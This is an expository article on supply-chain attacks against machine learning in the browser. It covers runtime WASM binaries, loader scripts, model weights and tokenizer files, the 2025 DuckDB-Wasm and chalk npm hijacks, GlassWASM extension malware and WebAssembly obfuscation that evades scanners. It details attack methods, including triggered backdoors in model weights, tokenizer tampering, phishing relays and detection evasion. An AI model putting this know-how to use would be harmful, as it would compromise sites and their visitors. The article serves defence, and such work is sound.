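# Supply-chain attacks on machine learning in the browser: runtimes, WebAssembly binaries, model weights and tokenizer files

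## What a web page downloads when it runs a model

Client-side machine learning means running a trained model inside the web page, on the visitor's device, instead of on a server. The visitor's text or voice need not leave the device, and the site's owner does not have to pay for servers to run the model. Before it can make a prediction, the page has to download a JavaScript library, an inference runtime (the software that executes a trained model), the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour) and some small configuration files. Several organisations write these files, and three different organisations often serve them.

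A supply-chain attack exploits that arrangement by altering something the website depends on instead of the website itself. For instance, an attacker might take over the account that publishes a library and alter the library, which affects everyone who then downloads it. A page that runs a model gives attackers more targets than an ordinary page, because it depends on compiled code and model files as well as scripts.

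A small text classifier that labels sentences positive or negative is enough to show all of these downloads. A developer can build one in three lines with Transformers.js, a JavaScript library from Hugging Face, which also runs the main model hub, a public site that hosts model files.

### Install and build

The developer first runs `npm i @huggingface/transformers`. npm is both the public registry for JavaScript packages and the tool that installs them. The command copies Transformers.js and the packages it needs into the project's folder. The most important of these packages is ONNX Runtime Web (`onnxruntime-web`), Microsoft's inference runtime for browsers. ONNX is an open file format for models. An ONNX file holds the computational graph, which lists the operations that the runtime applies to an input, and usually the weights.

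Transformers.js also works outside the browser, in the server-side environment Node. According to Hugging Face's *backends/onnx*, it imports a separate edition of the runtime for each environment and uses whichever fits. Installing it for a web page therefore also puts the Node edition on the developer's disk, though the page's visitors never run it.

The code is short. The developer imports `pipeline`, calls `pipeline('sentiment-analysis')` and passes a sentence to the resulting classifier. In Hugging Face's *The pipeline API*, the sentence "I love transformers!" gets the label POSITIVE with a score of 0.9998.

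In the next step, the build, a bundler such as Webpack or Rollup packs the developer's code and the libraries' JavaScript into one or a few files, which the site's own server delivers. A production site also needs WebAssembly binaries and model files, according to ONNX Runtime's deployment guide. By default, Transformers.js downloads both from servers other than the site's own.

Some developers skip the install and build steps. In *Experimenting with the proposed Cross-Origin Storage API in Transformers.js*, a post from Google's Chrome team, Steiner (2026) imports version 4.2.0 of the library from jsDelivr, a content delivery network (CDN), which is a set of third-party servers that send copies of files to browsers. On such a page, the browser downloads even the library from a third party when the user visits.

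### The first visit: runtime files

The remaining downloads start when a visitor opens the page and the code calls `pipeline`. Two of the files belong to the runtime.

The larger file is the WebAssembly (WASM) binary, a compiled file, usually built from C++ or Rust, that browsers run inside a sandbox. This one contains Microsoft's C++ engine. In the setup that Steiner examined in June 2026, it was called `ort-wasm-simd-threaded.asyncify.wasm` and was 4,733 kB. A speech recogniser and a sentiment classifier on the same page both used it. The browser fetched it from jsDelivr, from the folder for `onnxruntime-web` version `1.26.0-dev.20260416-b7804b056c`. This is a development build from April 2026, but the address at least specifies an exact version. Hugging Face's *Use custom models* also gives jsDelivr as the default source, but its link, for version 4.0.1, leads to a folder in the Transformers.js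 package rather than Microsoft's.

A WASM binary needs a loader script, the JavaScript that fetches the binary, starts it and controls which browser functions it can call. Microsoft's build process produces the two as a pair, with the same name and the endings `.wasm` and `.mjs`. Microsoft lists four such pairs in the current source, for different ways of using the processor and the graphics chip. Both files have to come from the same build. Otherwise, according to ONNX Runtime's *The ‘env’ Flags and Session Options*, the shortened function names in the two files don't match and the runtime fails to start. This failure exposes accidental mismatches but not tampering, because an attacker who edits a genuine build keeps the names.

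Microsoft has published the code that brings the loader into the page. Some builds of the runtime embed a copy of the loader, but the code uses that copy only if nobody has set another address, and Transformers.js sets the address to the CDN. If the loader is on another server and the page uses several threads, the code downloads the script, wraps it in a temporary "blob" address that belongs to the page's own origin, and imports it from there. It does this because browsers do not let a page start a background worker directly from another site's script. In other cases, it imports the script directly. The code never compares the script with a known hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file.

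jsDelivr takes the files under its `/npm/` addresses from the packages on npm, so the `onnxruntime-web` package installed in the developer's project folder already contains the runtime's binary and loader. By default, the visitor's browser downloads jsDelivr's copies instead. A lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of every package a project installs, covers the copies on the developer's disk.

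### The first visit: model files

The call to `pipeline` named a task but no model, so the library uses its default, `Xenova/distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english`, a small English language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The first part of the name, `Xenova`, is an account on the Hugging Face Hub, and a developer on the Transformers.js project uses the same handle. A developer who accepts the default is using a model repository that their own code doesn't name.

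The browser fetches the ONNX model, `config.json`, `tokenizer.json` and a small companion file, `tokenizer_config.json`, from this repository. By default, the model runs on the CPU, and the library then chooses a version with 8-bit weights to save bandwidth, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers.js*. `config.json` describes the model's architecture and lists the names of its labels. `tokenizer.json` maps text to the integer IDs the model reads and writes, and maps IDs back to text. Hugging Face's *Transformers.js v4 Preview* (2026) gives an example for another model, in which "Hello World" becomes the IDs 9906 and 4435.

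Once everything is loaded, the prediction takes four steps. The library turns the visitor's sentence into IDs using the tokenizer file. The runtime feeds the IDs through the computational graph and gets a raw score for each label. The library converts the scores into probabilities, then looks up the winning label's name in `config.json`.

All the model files come from the Hugging Face Hub, at addresses that contain `resolve/main`. The word `main` is a revision, a label for one state of a model repository, and Hugging Face's *utils/hub* gives it as the default. Because `main` is a branch, it points to a new state whenever someone with write access adds a commit to it. When Steiner followed the request for `config.json`, the Hub redirected the browser to a longer address containing the identifier of a fixed commit, beginning `0b6928ef`. The file therefore comes from one specific commit, but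 the Hub's server, not the page, selects that commit when the request arrives.

On later visits, the library can reuse files it has already downloaded. According to *env*, Hugging Face's reference for the library's settings, it stores models in the browser's cache, and it also stores the WASM binary and the loader script whenever a cache is available. In a preview of version 4, Hugging Face noted that the library cached only the binary and still needed the network for the loader. By release 4.0.0 the library cached both, so an application can work offline after its first load.

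Caching has mixed effects on an attack. A returning visitor with sound copies does not download new ones, and so avoids a file that somebody poisons later. A visitor who first came during the attack may keep the poisoned file after the server has gone back to the good one, until something clears the cache or the page requests a different address. Browsers also keep a separate cache for each site, to stop sites from spying on one another's visitors, so sound copies from one site do not protect the visitor on another. Steiner's speech recogniser had to download its 177 MB again when he opened the same application on a second site.

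### What a poisoned copy of each file could do

The table lists the text classifier's files with the defaults described above. The last column shows what an attacker could achieve by changing only the file in that row.

| Layer | Who made it | Default server | When it arrives | What a poisoned copy could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript package `@huggingface/transformers` | Hugging Face | npm, then the site's own server | Install; the build puts it into the bundle | Read and change anything on the page, send data out, and redirect every later download. An install script could also attack the developer's machine |
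| JavaScript of ONNX Runtime Web | Microsoft | npm, then the site's own server | Install; the build puts it into the bundle | The same |
| Loader script (`.mjs`) | Microsoft | jsDelivr | Visitor's browser | Read and change anything on the page, send data out, and give the WASM binary extra powers |
| WASM binary (`.wasm`) | Microsoft | jsDelivr | Visitor's browser | Observe inputs, falsify results, use up processor time; anything further only through functions that the loader supplies |
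| ONNX model (graph and weights) | The account Xenova | Hugging Face | Visitor's browser | Return wrong labels, always or only when the input contains a chosen trigger |
| `config.json` | The account Xenova | Hugging Face | Visitor's browser | Swap the names of the labels, so that hostile text counts as positive |
| `tokenizer.json` | The account Xenova | Hugging Face | Visitor's browser | Turn words into the wrong IDs, so that the model judges a different text; in a text generator, also rewrite the output |

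The damage from tampered model files depends on what the page does with the model's output. A wrong label seems to do little harm in a demo that sorts film reviews. If a site uses the same kind of classifier to filter abuse or flag fraudulent messages, a wrong label is all an attacker wants, and the files can produce one even when every script on the page works as intended.

### The browser sandbox

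A poisoned loader script can do far more than a poisoned WASM binary, although the browser downloads the two files together. *WebAssembly and Security* (Perrone and Romano, 2024), a review of 121 papers, lists security among the format's design goals: the browser should validate the code and run it in an isolated, memory-safe environment. A WASM module works on its own linear memory, a plain array of bytes, and has no built-in means of opening a network connection, reading a cookie or altering the page. It declares the outside functions it needs as imports, and it can call only those that the loader script supplies.

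A poisoned binary can still do harm within these limits. The visitor's sentence passes through its memory as a row of IDs, and the binary computes the scores, so it can return any scores its author chooses. It can also use the visitor's processor for other work, and Perrone and Romano mention cryptocurrency mining. Finally, it can call its imports in an order or with arguments that nobody planned for. The risk depends on what the imports do. Functions for timing and memory management give the binary little access, whereas an import that runs any text as JavaScript would give it access to the whole page.

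The loader script is ordinary JavaScript and has no such restrictions. Scripts in a page share the same rights, wherever they came from. They can read what the visitor types and much of what the site has stored in the browser, change what the visitor sees, and send data to outside servers. The browser does isolate the page as a whole, so unless the browser has a flaw, a script cannot read files on the visitor's disk without permission or look into other sites open in other tabs. But on a page where people log in or pay, the valuable data is in the page itself, where its scripts can reach it.

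A site can limit its scripts' network access with a Content Security Policy, a list of the servers from which a page may load code and to which it may send data. A strict policy is hard to combine with the usual setup for running a model in the browser. Multi-threading in ONNX Runtime Web relies on inline workers, which may not work under such a policy, according to ONNX Runtime's documentation, so a developer who wants the extra speed has a reason to loosen it. A policy that allows scripts from all of jsDelivr, rather than from a specific path, also allows any package on npm, including one the attacker uploaded.

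### WebLLM: compiled code for each kind of model

Transformers.js runs very different models on one binary, while WebLLM, a library for running chat models in the browser, uses a binary compiled for each kind of model. According to MLC LLM's *WebLLM Javascript SDK*, a model needs two downloads besides WebLLM itself. One is the weights, in the project's own format and with the tokenizer files. The other is a "model library", a WASM file that contains the compiled inference logic. The right library depends on the model's architecture, how strongly its weights have been compressed, some memory settings and the platform.

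Models that agree on these points can share a library. In the guide's example, the mathematics model WizardMath runs on the library for Mistral 7B. An attacker who poisoned the Mistral library would reach the users of every model that uses it, without changing any weights.

The page also downloads files from more servers. MLC keeps its prebuilt libraries in a GitHub repository, and a developer who compiles a library for another model follows the same pattern, with the weights on Hugging Face and the WASM file on GitHub. In the example, both addresses point to a branch named `main`. On a page set up this way, the owner of the GitHub repository can replace the compiled code and the owner of the Hugging Face repository can replace the weights, without any edit to the page.

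### Hashes, version ranges and moving references

A mutable reference is a name that its owner can point at new contents. The branch `main` and npm tags are examples. While version 4 of Transformers.js was in preview, `npm i @huggingface/transformers@next` installed the latest preview Hugging Face had published. ONNX Runtime's deployment guide shows how to load the WASM binary from `onnxruntime-web@dev` on the CDNs jsDelivr or unpkg. The `dev` tag moves with each new development build.

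Version ranges have a similar effect on packages. When a developer installs a package, npm normally writes a range such as `^4.2.0` into the project's list of dependencies, which allows any version from 4.2.0 up to, but not including, 5.0.0. An install months later can bring in newer code that the developer has never looked at, unless a lockfile fixes the version.

A fixed reference, by contrast, always points to the same content. An exact version number such as `onnxruntime-web@1.17.3` is one example, because npm does not let publishers change the contents of a released version. A commit hash is another, and Transformers.js accepts one in place of `main` through its `revision` option.

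Pinning the reference to one version stops an attacker who can only publish new versions, but not one who controls the server, which can send different bytes from the same address. Only a hash can confirm that the expected file arrived. If any byte of the file changes, the hash changes too, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. This protection works only if the expected hash comes from somewhere the attacker does not control, and something computes the received file's hash and compares the two before the page uses the file.

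That comparison rarely happens for model files. Steiner writes that most applications have "no practical way to verify" that the CDN sent the right bytes. He describes a proposal, Cross-Origin Storage, that would let sites share large files and have the browser check each file's hash when a site stores it. As of June 2026, no browser had built it in. Browsers have an older hash check for scripts, Subresource Integrity, but a page has to request it for each file.

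Even finding the expected hash can be difficult, as nico-martin found while adding support for Cross-Origin Storage in *feat*, a code change proposed for Transformers.js in early 2026. The Hub stores large ONNX files separately and publishes a SHA-256 hash for each, but it keeps `config.json` and `tokenizer.json` directly in the repository, where the library finds no such hash. The library reads the published hashes from `main` on the Hub, so they can reveal whether a file was corrupted or altered on its way from the repository. They can't reveal that an attacker changed the file in the repository itself, because the published hash would change to match.

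A developer can record the hashes in the page's own code instead. Microsoft's runtime lets a page supply the WASM binary as raw bytes through the `wasmBinary` setting, so the page can check them first. For model files, the `env.fetch` setting lets the page replace the library's download function. Hugging Face's *Releases* describes this as a way to add passwords or cancel requests, but a replacement function could also compute each file's hash and discard any file that doesn't match.

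The simpler course is to copy everything to the site's own server. The developer points `wasmPaths` to the copied runtime files. For the model, the developer sets `allowRemoteModels` to false and `allowLocalModels`, which is off by default in the browser, to true. Visitors' browsers then download nothing from jsDelivr or Hugging Face, and security depends on whether the files were sound when the developer copied them.

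## The hijacked DuckDB-Wasm package of September 2025

A site that serves its own runtime files still usually copies them from an npm package, and anyone who controls the publisher's npm account can change what that package contains. In September 2025 an attacker took over such an account at DuckDB, an open-source database project, and altered packages including `@duckdb/duckdb-wasm`, which runs the database inside a web page.

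DuckDB-Wasm combines JavaScript with a database engine compiled to a WASM binary, and developers install it from npm. Packages that run models in the browser have the same structure, so an attacker who took over the account behind an inference runtime could use the same method.

### How the attacker got into the account

On 8 September, DuckDB's maintainers received an email from an address at `npmjs.help` (npm's real site is `npmjs.com`). The email asked them to reset their two-factor authentication (2FA), the second proof of identity that npm requires after the password. One maintainer "found it somewhat reasonable" and followed the link, according to the project's post-mortem (DuckDB, 2025).

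The link led to a perfect copy of the npm site. The maintainer logged in as `duckdb_admin`, passed the 2FA step and then reset his 2FA as the email had asked. The copy displayed his real profile and settings because it forwarded everything he did to the real npm and passed back the results. His 2FA code was still valid when it reached npm, so the attacker got a logged-in session. The attacker then created an API token, a credential that lets a program publish packages, and used it to release the malicious versions.

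The maintainer's browser did not fill in his password, because it had none stored for `npmjs.help`. DuckDB's team wrote that this should have been a red flag, but several developers in a Hacker News discussion of the attack replied that autofill fails so often on genuine sites that people stop noticing. Emails about 2FA were also familiar. One developer in the discussion had been getting reminders from npm to turn it on since 2022.

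Passkeys and hardware security keys protect users even if they don't notice that a site is fake. Both use WebAuthn, a browser standard that ties each credential to one domain. A browser will not use a credential for `npmjs.com` on `npmjs.help`, so the relay would have had nothing to forward. GitHub, which owns npm, has since advised maintainers to use WebAuthn instead of one-time codes. According to Datadog Security Labs' *decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers*, GitHub also recommends replacing tokens with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a build job that the maintainers have approved.

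The npm registry could also block new releases for a day after an account resets its 2FA or adds a token, as the founder of the security company Socket proposed in the Hacker News discussion. The DuckDB attacker did both shortly before publishing.

### Hours online and downloads

Version 1.29.2 of DuckDB-Wasm appeared on npm at 01:11 UTC on 9 September, according to Socket's founder. By 01:13 the attacker had also released version 1.3.3 of three packages for Node: `duckdb`, `@duckdb/node-api` and `@duckdb/node-bindings`. Eriksen's *duckdb npm packages compromised* reports that the security company Aikido got its first alert at 01:16. The previous clean version of DuckDB-Wasm was 1.29.1. A project that allowed `^1.29.1` and had no lockfile would have accepted 1.29.2 as a routine bug fix, unless it had a cooldown for new releases.

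DuckDB's team noticed the attack within four hours and held an emergency call at 7 AM. The attacker had not locked them out, so they could change their passwords, tokens and keys immediately. They also tried to withdraw the malicious versions, but npm blocked this because other packages depended on them, so the team had to ask npm's support staff to delete them. In the meantime, they marked the versions as deprecated, which makes npm print a warning but still allows installation. They also released DuckDB-Wasm 1.30.0 so that anyone installing the latest version would get a clean one.

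It is unclear how long the malicious versions were available without a warning. DuckDB says it responded immediately by deprecating them, which suggests four or five hours. Semgrep's *chalk, debug and color on npm compromised in new supply chain attack* (2025) gives seven to nine hours.

The number of downloads is also uncertain. DuckDB's advisory originally stated, based on npm's statistics, that nobody had downloaded the malicious versions. Other developers doubted this, and a DuckDB maintainer removed the sentence because the statistics lag. Socket had already observed installations. The withdrawn claim is still in the public vulnerability record, OSV's *DuckDB NPM packages 1.3.3 and 1.29.2 briefly compromised with malware* (2025), last modified in April 2026. JFrog's *New compromised packages identified in largest npm attack in history* lists five downloads for the malicious `duckdb`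 release and has no figure for DuckDB-Wasm.

Even an exact download count would be a poor measure of the harm. Automated systems download new npm releases within minutes, and most of those copies never reach a web page. But a single download by a busy site's build server could expose all of that site's visitors. Brown (2025) writes in *Critical npm supply chain attack response* that the DuckDB incident did not affect customers of Vercel, a large web host.

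### The chalk and debug campaign

About ten hours before the DuckDB releases, another maintainer, Josh Junon, had acknowledged falling for a phishing email from the same campaign. Junon, known online as Qix, helps maintain `chalk`, which colours text in a terminal, and `debug`, which prints diagnostic messages. The same trick, a fake npm login page, captured his password and 2FA code (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The attackers then changed the email address on his account. In *We Got Lucky*, Junon told Eriksen that he couldn't get back in for nearly 12 hours.

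The attackers used his account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages that together had about 2.6 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions of the most popular ones were online for only about two hours, but JFrog counted more than 2.5 million downloads of them. The cloud security company Wiz found the malicious code in about 10% of the cloud environments it monitors (*Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack*).

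In *DuckDB npm Account Compromised in Continuing Supply Chain Attack*, Socket researchers van der Zee and Gooding (2025) found exactly the same obfuscated code in the DuckDB packages as in Junon's. DuckDB's maintainers confirmed that they had received the same phishing email.

The code stole cryptocurrency from website visitors. It checked whether the visitor's browser had a cryptocurrency wallet, then replaced the functions the page used to communicate with servers. When a response contained a wallet address, the code swapped in one of the attackers' addresses. It also intercepted requests to the wallet and changed the payment's recipient just before the wallet displayed the confirmation prompt. To make the change harder to spot, it chose the attackers' address that differed from the original by the fewest characters.

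The thieves earned little. Estimates for the whole campaign range from about $500 (JFrog) to about $1,000 after two days (Obici, *How to survive supply-chain attacks*). One reason is that people discovered the code quickly. It called `fetch`, a function that older versions of Node lack, so some developers' builds crashed, according to Fortuna (*The npm chalk and debug attack proves again*). A user also noticed that a version of `debug` on npm did not exist in the project's GitHub repository.

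Fortuna adds that the attackers used the same code in every package, which made it easy for security companies to recognise. That probably explains why Aikido's alert came only five minutes after the first DuckDB release. New code might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Eriksen found DuckDB an odd target for this malware because the database mostly runs on servers, where there are no wallets to steal from. This is true of the three Node packages, but DuckDB-Wasm runs in the browser. Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting @duckdb/duckdb-wasm package, versions =1.29.2* (2025) describes the malicious code as monitoring network traffic there and redirecting payments.

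### The file that carried the malicious code

DuckDB's advisory does not name the file the attacker changed in DuckDB-Wasm, but it was almost certainly JavaScript. The malicious code that van der Zee and Gooding identified is JavaScript, and according to Semgrep, the attackers added it to Junon's packages as a single line in `index.js`. The code also had to replace the page's `fetch` function, which a script can do directly but a WASM binary could do only with help from its loader script.

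The WASM binary in version 1.29.2 was therefore probably DuckDB's own, unaltered build. If so, neither comparing its hash with that of a genuine build nor scanning it for malware would have detected the attack. The browser's WebAssembly sandbox would not have helped either, because the malicious script ran outside it with full access to the page.

### How JavaScript controls the lower layers

Obici points out that an installed package has the same permissions as the site's own code. On a page that runs a model, it can therefore control every other download. In Transformers.js, JavaScript code sets the source of the WASM binary, model files and tokenizer files, and runs any hash checks the developer has added.

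An attacker who controls the library can therefore replace a model by changing one address. The original files on jsDelivr and Hugging Face stay intact, so inspecting them will not reveal the change.

The malicious code in the DuckDB attack rewrote server responses before the rest of the page's code received them. The same method would work on model files, so an attacker could alter a few entries in `tokenizer.json` as it arrived. A hash check in the page's code might not catch this, because a malicious script can also replace the function that computes the hash. The check is safe only if the site's code runs first and keeps its own copy of the original function.

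The September malware was too crude for this. In the simplified version that Obici published, the replacement `fetch` function converts every non-JSON response to text and back, which corrupts binary files. A WASM binary or an ONNX model downloaded through it would probably have failed to load. An attacker targeting pages with models would have to leave binary files alone or handle them separately.

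The lower layers have no comparable control over JavaScript. Poisoned weights can falsify a prediction, but they can't make the page download a different runtime. A developer who has time to examine only one layer closely should choose the JavaScript. The other layers still need checks, because an attacker may gain access to a model repository or a CDN without touching any npm package.

LavaMoat, a tool from the makers of the MetaMask wallet, reduces JavaScript's power by giving each package only the permissions it needs, based on a list of the functions it may use. It also freezes the browser's built-in functions so that no package can replace them. Obici describes how the malicious version of `chalk` fails with an error when it tries to replace `fetch` on a page protected this way.

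LavaMoat can generate its permission lists automatically, but a developer who does this while a malicious package is installed may approve the malware's permissions too. Obici's company, OtterSec, found ways around the protection when it audited part of the tool in late 2024. An inference library would be harder to restrict than `chalk` because it needs to download files and start WASM binaries. A hijacked version could misuse those permissions without replacing anything.

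### Attacks on visitors and attacks on developers

Attackers on npm target the developers who install a package more often than the visitors to those developers' sites. On 26 August 2025, two weeks before the DuckDB attack, attackers compromised Nx, a popular tool for building software. Their code collected passwords and tokens from developers' machines and posted them publicly on GitHub. Eriksen recounts that the attackers then used the tokens to make private repositories public. Fortuna mentions a 2021 case in which hijacked versions of the package UAParser.js installed password stealers and cryptocurrency miners on developers' machines.

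Developers are attractive targets because their machines often hold credentials for company servers and for other packages, and each stolen npm token can enable another attack. Malware aimed at developers can also run during installation, whereas malware aimed at a site's visitors has to get through the build process, reach a live page and run in the browser of a visitor who has something worth stealing.

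Junon called the attackers' narrow choice of target "the bullet we dodged". His packages run on developers' laptops and company servers as well as in web pages, so the attackers could have stolen far more than cryptocurrency.

The two kinds of attack also require different clean-up. A developer whose credentials have leaked has to replace them, while the owner of a site that has served malware to visitors has to rebuild it with a clean version of the package and publish it again. Wiz's *qix npm package supply chain compromise* (2025) explains that the September code reached visitors when a site included a malicious version in its build. Copies already on live sites remain after npm deletes that version. Developers can learn about the problem from advisories and `npm audit`, but visitors have no reason to suspect a package they have never heard of.

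The lists of affected packages that JFrog, Semgrep and Fortuna published include none of the main browser inference packages, such as ONNX Runtime Web, Transformers.js, TensorFlow.js (Google's machine learning library for JavaScript) and WebLLM. The lists cover only the September campaign, so they do not rule out a compromise at another time.

An attacker who hijacked an inference package could steal not only cryptocurrency but also private text, such as messages or medical questions that people may type into a page because the model runs on their own device.

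## Malware compiled to WebAssembly, and why audit tools miss it

The DuckDB attacker almost certainly put the malicious code in JavaScript and left the WASM binary unchanged. In June 2026, however, the security company Socket found malware with nearly all of its logic in a WASM binary, in two extensions for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. *GlassWASM* (Edwards, 2026) describes how the malware worked.

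### The GlassWASM extensions

The extensions were on Open VSX, the default registry for editors derived from Visual Studio Code, such as Cursor and Windsurf. One account uploaded both, on 9 and 10 June. They imitated two little-known extensions from Microsoft's marketplace, a black colour theme and a debugger for blockchain programs. The attacker copied the publisher names, version numbers, descriptions and links to the original authors' code. Microsoft's marketplace ties each publisher name to a verified owner, so the same trick would have failed there. On Open VSX, the main giveaway was the name of the uploading account.

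The attacker wrote the malware in Go and compiled it with TinyGo, which produces small binaries, into an 825 kB WASM file with 478 functions, all stripped of their names. Each extension also contained a renamed copy of TinyGo's standard loader script and added JavaScript that started the module. The editor ran this code automatically after it finished starting up.

Once running, the module queried a public server of the Solana blockchain for recent transactions to one wallet. The attacker had attached a memo containing the address of another server to some of these transactions. The module inserted this address into a command for macOS, Linux or Windows that downloads a script and runs it immediately. The attacker could switch servers by posting a new memo, without changing the extensions. The server delivered no script when Socket tested it two days after the upload, so the attacker's final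 aim is unknown.

Edwards does not say what first drew Socket's attention to the extensions, but a text search would not have flagged them, because the attacker had encrypted the web addresses and commands and the module decrypted them only in memory. Socket searched the raw file for the blockchain server, the wallet and the command functions and found nothing. The file did contain a constant from a known cipher and field names that match Solana's transaction format. Socket's researchers translated the module into C, ran it with harmless substitutes for its imports and read the decrypted text in a copy of its memory. In another run, they fed it a prepared reply from the blockchain and logged its commands instead of executing them.

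Edwards links the extensions, with medium confidence, to the developer of GlassWorm, a campaign that compromised more than 400 packages, extensions and code repositories between about November 2025 and March 2026. GlassWorm's earlier loaders were obfuscated JavaScript. Socket's researchers think the developer moved to WebAssembly to avoid detection.

This malware would not work in a web page because its last step calls `child_process`, the Node module that starts other programs. Editor extensions can use Node's functions, but a web page cannot, and it cannot run a command on the visitor's computer.

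The rest would also work in a browser. A page can load a WASM file full of encrypted text, and it can query a blockchain with `fetch` if its Content Security Policy allows the connection. TinyGo's loader also supplies general-purpose imports, such as `valueGet` and `valueCall`, that let a module read JavaScript objects and call their functions. In a page, the module could use them to read what the visitor types and send it elsewhere, so the WebAssembly sandbox would offer very little protection. An attacker would have to replace Microsoft's loader as well as the binary to give ONNX Runtime Web such imports.

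### What npm audit sends and receives

`npm audit` checks only npm packages, so it would not have covered these two Open VSX extensions. If the same module had been in an npm package, the command would have caught it only after somebody reported that package.

`npm audit` starts from the project's dependency tree, the list of installed packages and everything they depend on. It sends the name and versions of each package to the registry, according to the copy of npm's manual that Debian hosts. It skips any package that states no version. The registry returns the matching advisories, each with a package name, an ID, a title, a severity, a link and the range of affected versions, as npm documents. The command then finds which other packages in the tree depend on an affected version and prints the results. The advisories come from a database that GitHub (2021) maintains.

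The command never opens a package's code or computes a hash of a WASM binary. A new malicious release therefore passes until somebody publishes an advisory, as happened with the hijacked versions of the library axios in March 2026. An altered binary on a CDN passes because the project still lists the same package name and version. A model file from Hugging Face passes because it is not an npm package, so the command never looks up its name in the database.

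For a long time, the advisories mostly covered accidental vulnerabilities. Malware does not qualify for the public CVE numbers normally given to vulnerabilities, so GitHub began to publish separate malware advisories. In March 2026 it added optional malware alerts to Dependabot, its tool for monitoring and updating dependencies (GitHub, *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies*, 2026). Its database now also imports reports from a shared collection of malicious packages (GitHub, *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*).

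The larger database helps, but the alerts still depend on a match with a known package. OSV's *MAL-2026-5383* (2026) is a typical entry. It covers `@doaction/wasm-loader`, an npm package that contained no WebAssembly and sent data about the installing machine to an outside server. The entry lists the package name and two versions, 9.9.9 and 99.99.99. It also records the SHA-256 hash of one of the package's files, but `npm audit` doesn't send file hashes for the registry to compare. If the attacker published the same files under a new name, the command would report nothing.

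### What other tools read

Composition scanners list the open-source components in a product and look them up in advisory databases. Most read the same package lists and lockfiles as `npm audit`, and some also recognise known files by their hashes. A matching hash can confirm that a WASM binary is a genuine release, if the scanner's maker has recorded that release. An unfamiliar hash shows only that the file is new or different. These scanners also have trouble identifying libraries compiled into the binary. Microsoft compiles ONNX Runtime together with other C++ libraries, such as the one that reads the ONNX format, and npm's dependency tree doesn't list them. An `.onnx` file usually doesn't appear in the scan.

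A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of a product's components in a standard format. The command `npm sbom` generates one from the dependency tree, so it leaves out anything that the browser downloads later. A developer can add the WASM binary and the model files by hand, with their hashes. This helps after an incident, when the site's owner needs to find out quickly whether a known bad file is in use. But an SBOM doesn't show whether the files it lists are safe. If the binary was already poisoned when the developer added it, the SBOM will contain the poisoned file's hash.

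JavaScript malware scanners look for suspicious patterns in scripts, such as long encoded strings or calls to `eval`, which runs text as code. According to Edwards, most of these tools do not disassemble `.wasm` files, so they scan only the script that loads the module. He recommends treating any package that combines a WASM module with a small loader script as high-risk. That advice is hard to follow on a site that runs models, because ONNX Runtime Web and DuckDB-Wasm both fit that description.

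A more practical check is to compare a new binary's imports with those of the previous release. A new import is visible even if the attacker has encrypted everything else. Its purpose may not be obvious, though, because the build process shortens the function names in ONNX Runtime's files. A reviewer has to consult the loader to find out what each import does.

Model scanners, such as the open-source tools Picklescan and ModelScan, mainly look for code that runs when a program loads a model. They mostly target pickle, a Python format in which a file can call almost any Python function. An ONNX file contains a graph and numbers instead of Python code, so a pickle scanner has nothing to find. Some commercial scanners also check ONNX graphs for unusual structures. No scanner can detect from the weights alone that a model will mislabel one particular phrase.

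General antivirus engines accept any type of file, but they seldom recognise malicious WebAssembly. *The Promise and Pitfalls of WebAssembly* (2025) reports a test of 4,606 different WASM binaries from real websites on VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through dozens of engines. VirusTotal could not take 179 because of their size. The engines flagged 8 of the other 4,427, and all 8 were cryptocurrency miners. This result could mean that the remaining files were harmless or that the engines recognised only miners.

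In *AndroWasm*, Soi, Sanna and colleagues (2026) took a simple piece of Android ransomware, which 27 of 66 engines on VirusTotal flagged, and moved its encryption routine into a WASM module. Only 7 engines flagged the new version, compared with an average of 14 for versions disguised with conventional obfuscation. The engines had recognised the original by its Android code, which no longer contained the routine. This was one toy program on a phone, and a second test, with spyware, was uninformative because only one engine flagged either version.

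### Hiding JavaScript malware in WebAssembly

*Wobfuscator*, by Romano, Lehmann and colleagues, had shown in 2022 that the same method works against scanners for web pages. Their tool moves selected parts of a script into WebAssembly. One of its seven rules removes a telling word such as `eval` from the script and stores it in a WebAssembly module's memory. When the script runs, it reads the word back and calls the function of that name. Other rules route function calls, loops and conditions through the module. The program behaves as before, but a scanner that reads only the JavaScript no longer finds the patterns it has learned.

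The team trained four malware detectors on part of a collection of 43,499 malicious and 149,677 harmless JavaScript files, and kept some of the remaining files for testing. The table shows recall, the share of malicious files that a detector catches, before and after the tool applies its default changes. The team tested one detector, JStap, in two modes.

| Detector | What it analyses | Recall before | Recall after |
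|---|---|---|---|
| Cujo | Sequences of words and symbols | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Zozzle | Names and where they occur | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| JaSt | Sequences of syntax elements | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| JStap, sequence mode | Flow of data and control | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| JStap, value mode | The same, with names and values | 0.98 | 0.18 |

The researchers left out files that a detector could not parse. For Cujo, this removed more than half of the altered files, so its two figures are not strictly comparable, but the drop is too large for the missing files to explain all of it. To check that the changes did not break anything, the researchers also converted six popular npm libraries, including `chalk` and `debug`, which attackers hijacked in 2025. All 2,017 of the libraries' own tests still passed.

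Later work has found smaller effects. *The WASM Cloak* (2025) describes a similar conversion of fingerprinting scripts, which identify visitors by the characteristics of their devices. On an older test set with only 18 fingerprinting scripts, a detector caught 8 after conversion instead of 14, reducing its recall from 77.78% to 44.44%. On scripts from current websites, recall fell only from 86.40% to 81.28%. When the researchers retrained the detector on a balanced mixture that included converted scripts, it did equally well on converted and unconverted scripts.

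Browser defences that intercept calls to sensitive functions still worked on code compiled to WebAssembly, because a call looks the same from JavaScript or WebAssembly. But they failed against a technique that identifies browsers by timing computations inside a WebAssembly module, because it hardly uses the functions they intercept. A poisoned inference runtime could evade them in the same way, since it can falsify scores without making unusual calls.

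### Detectors for WASM binaries

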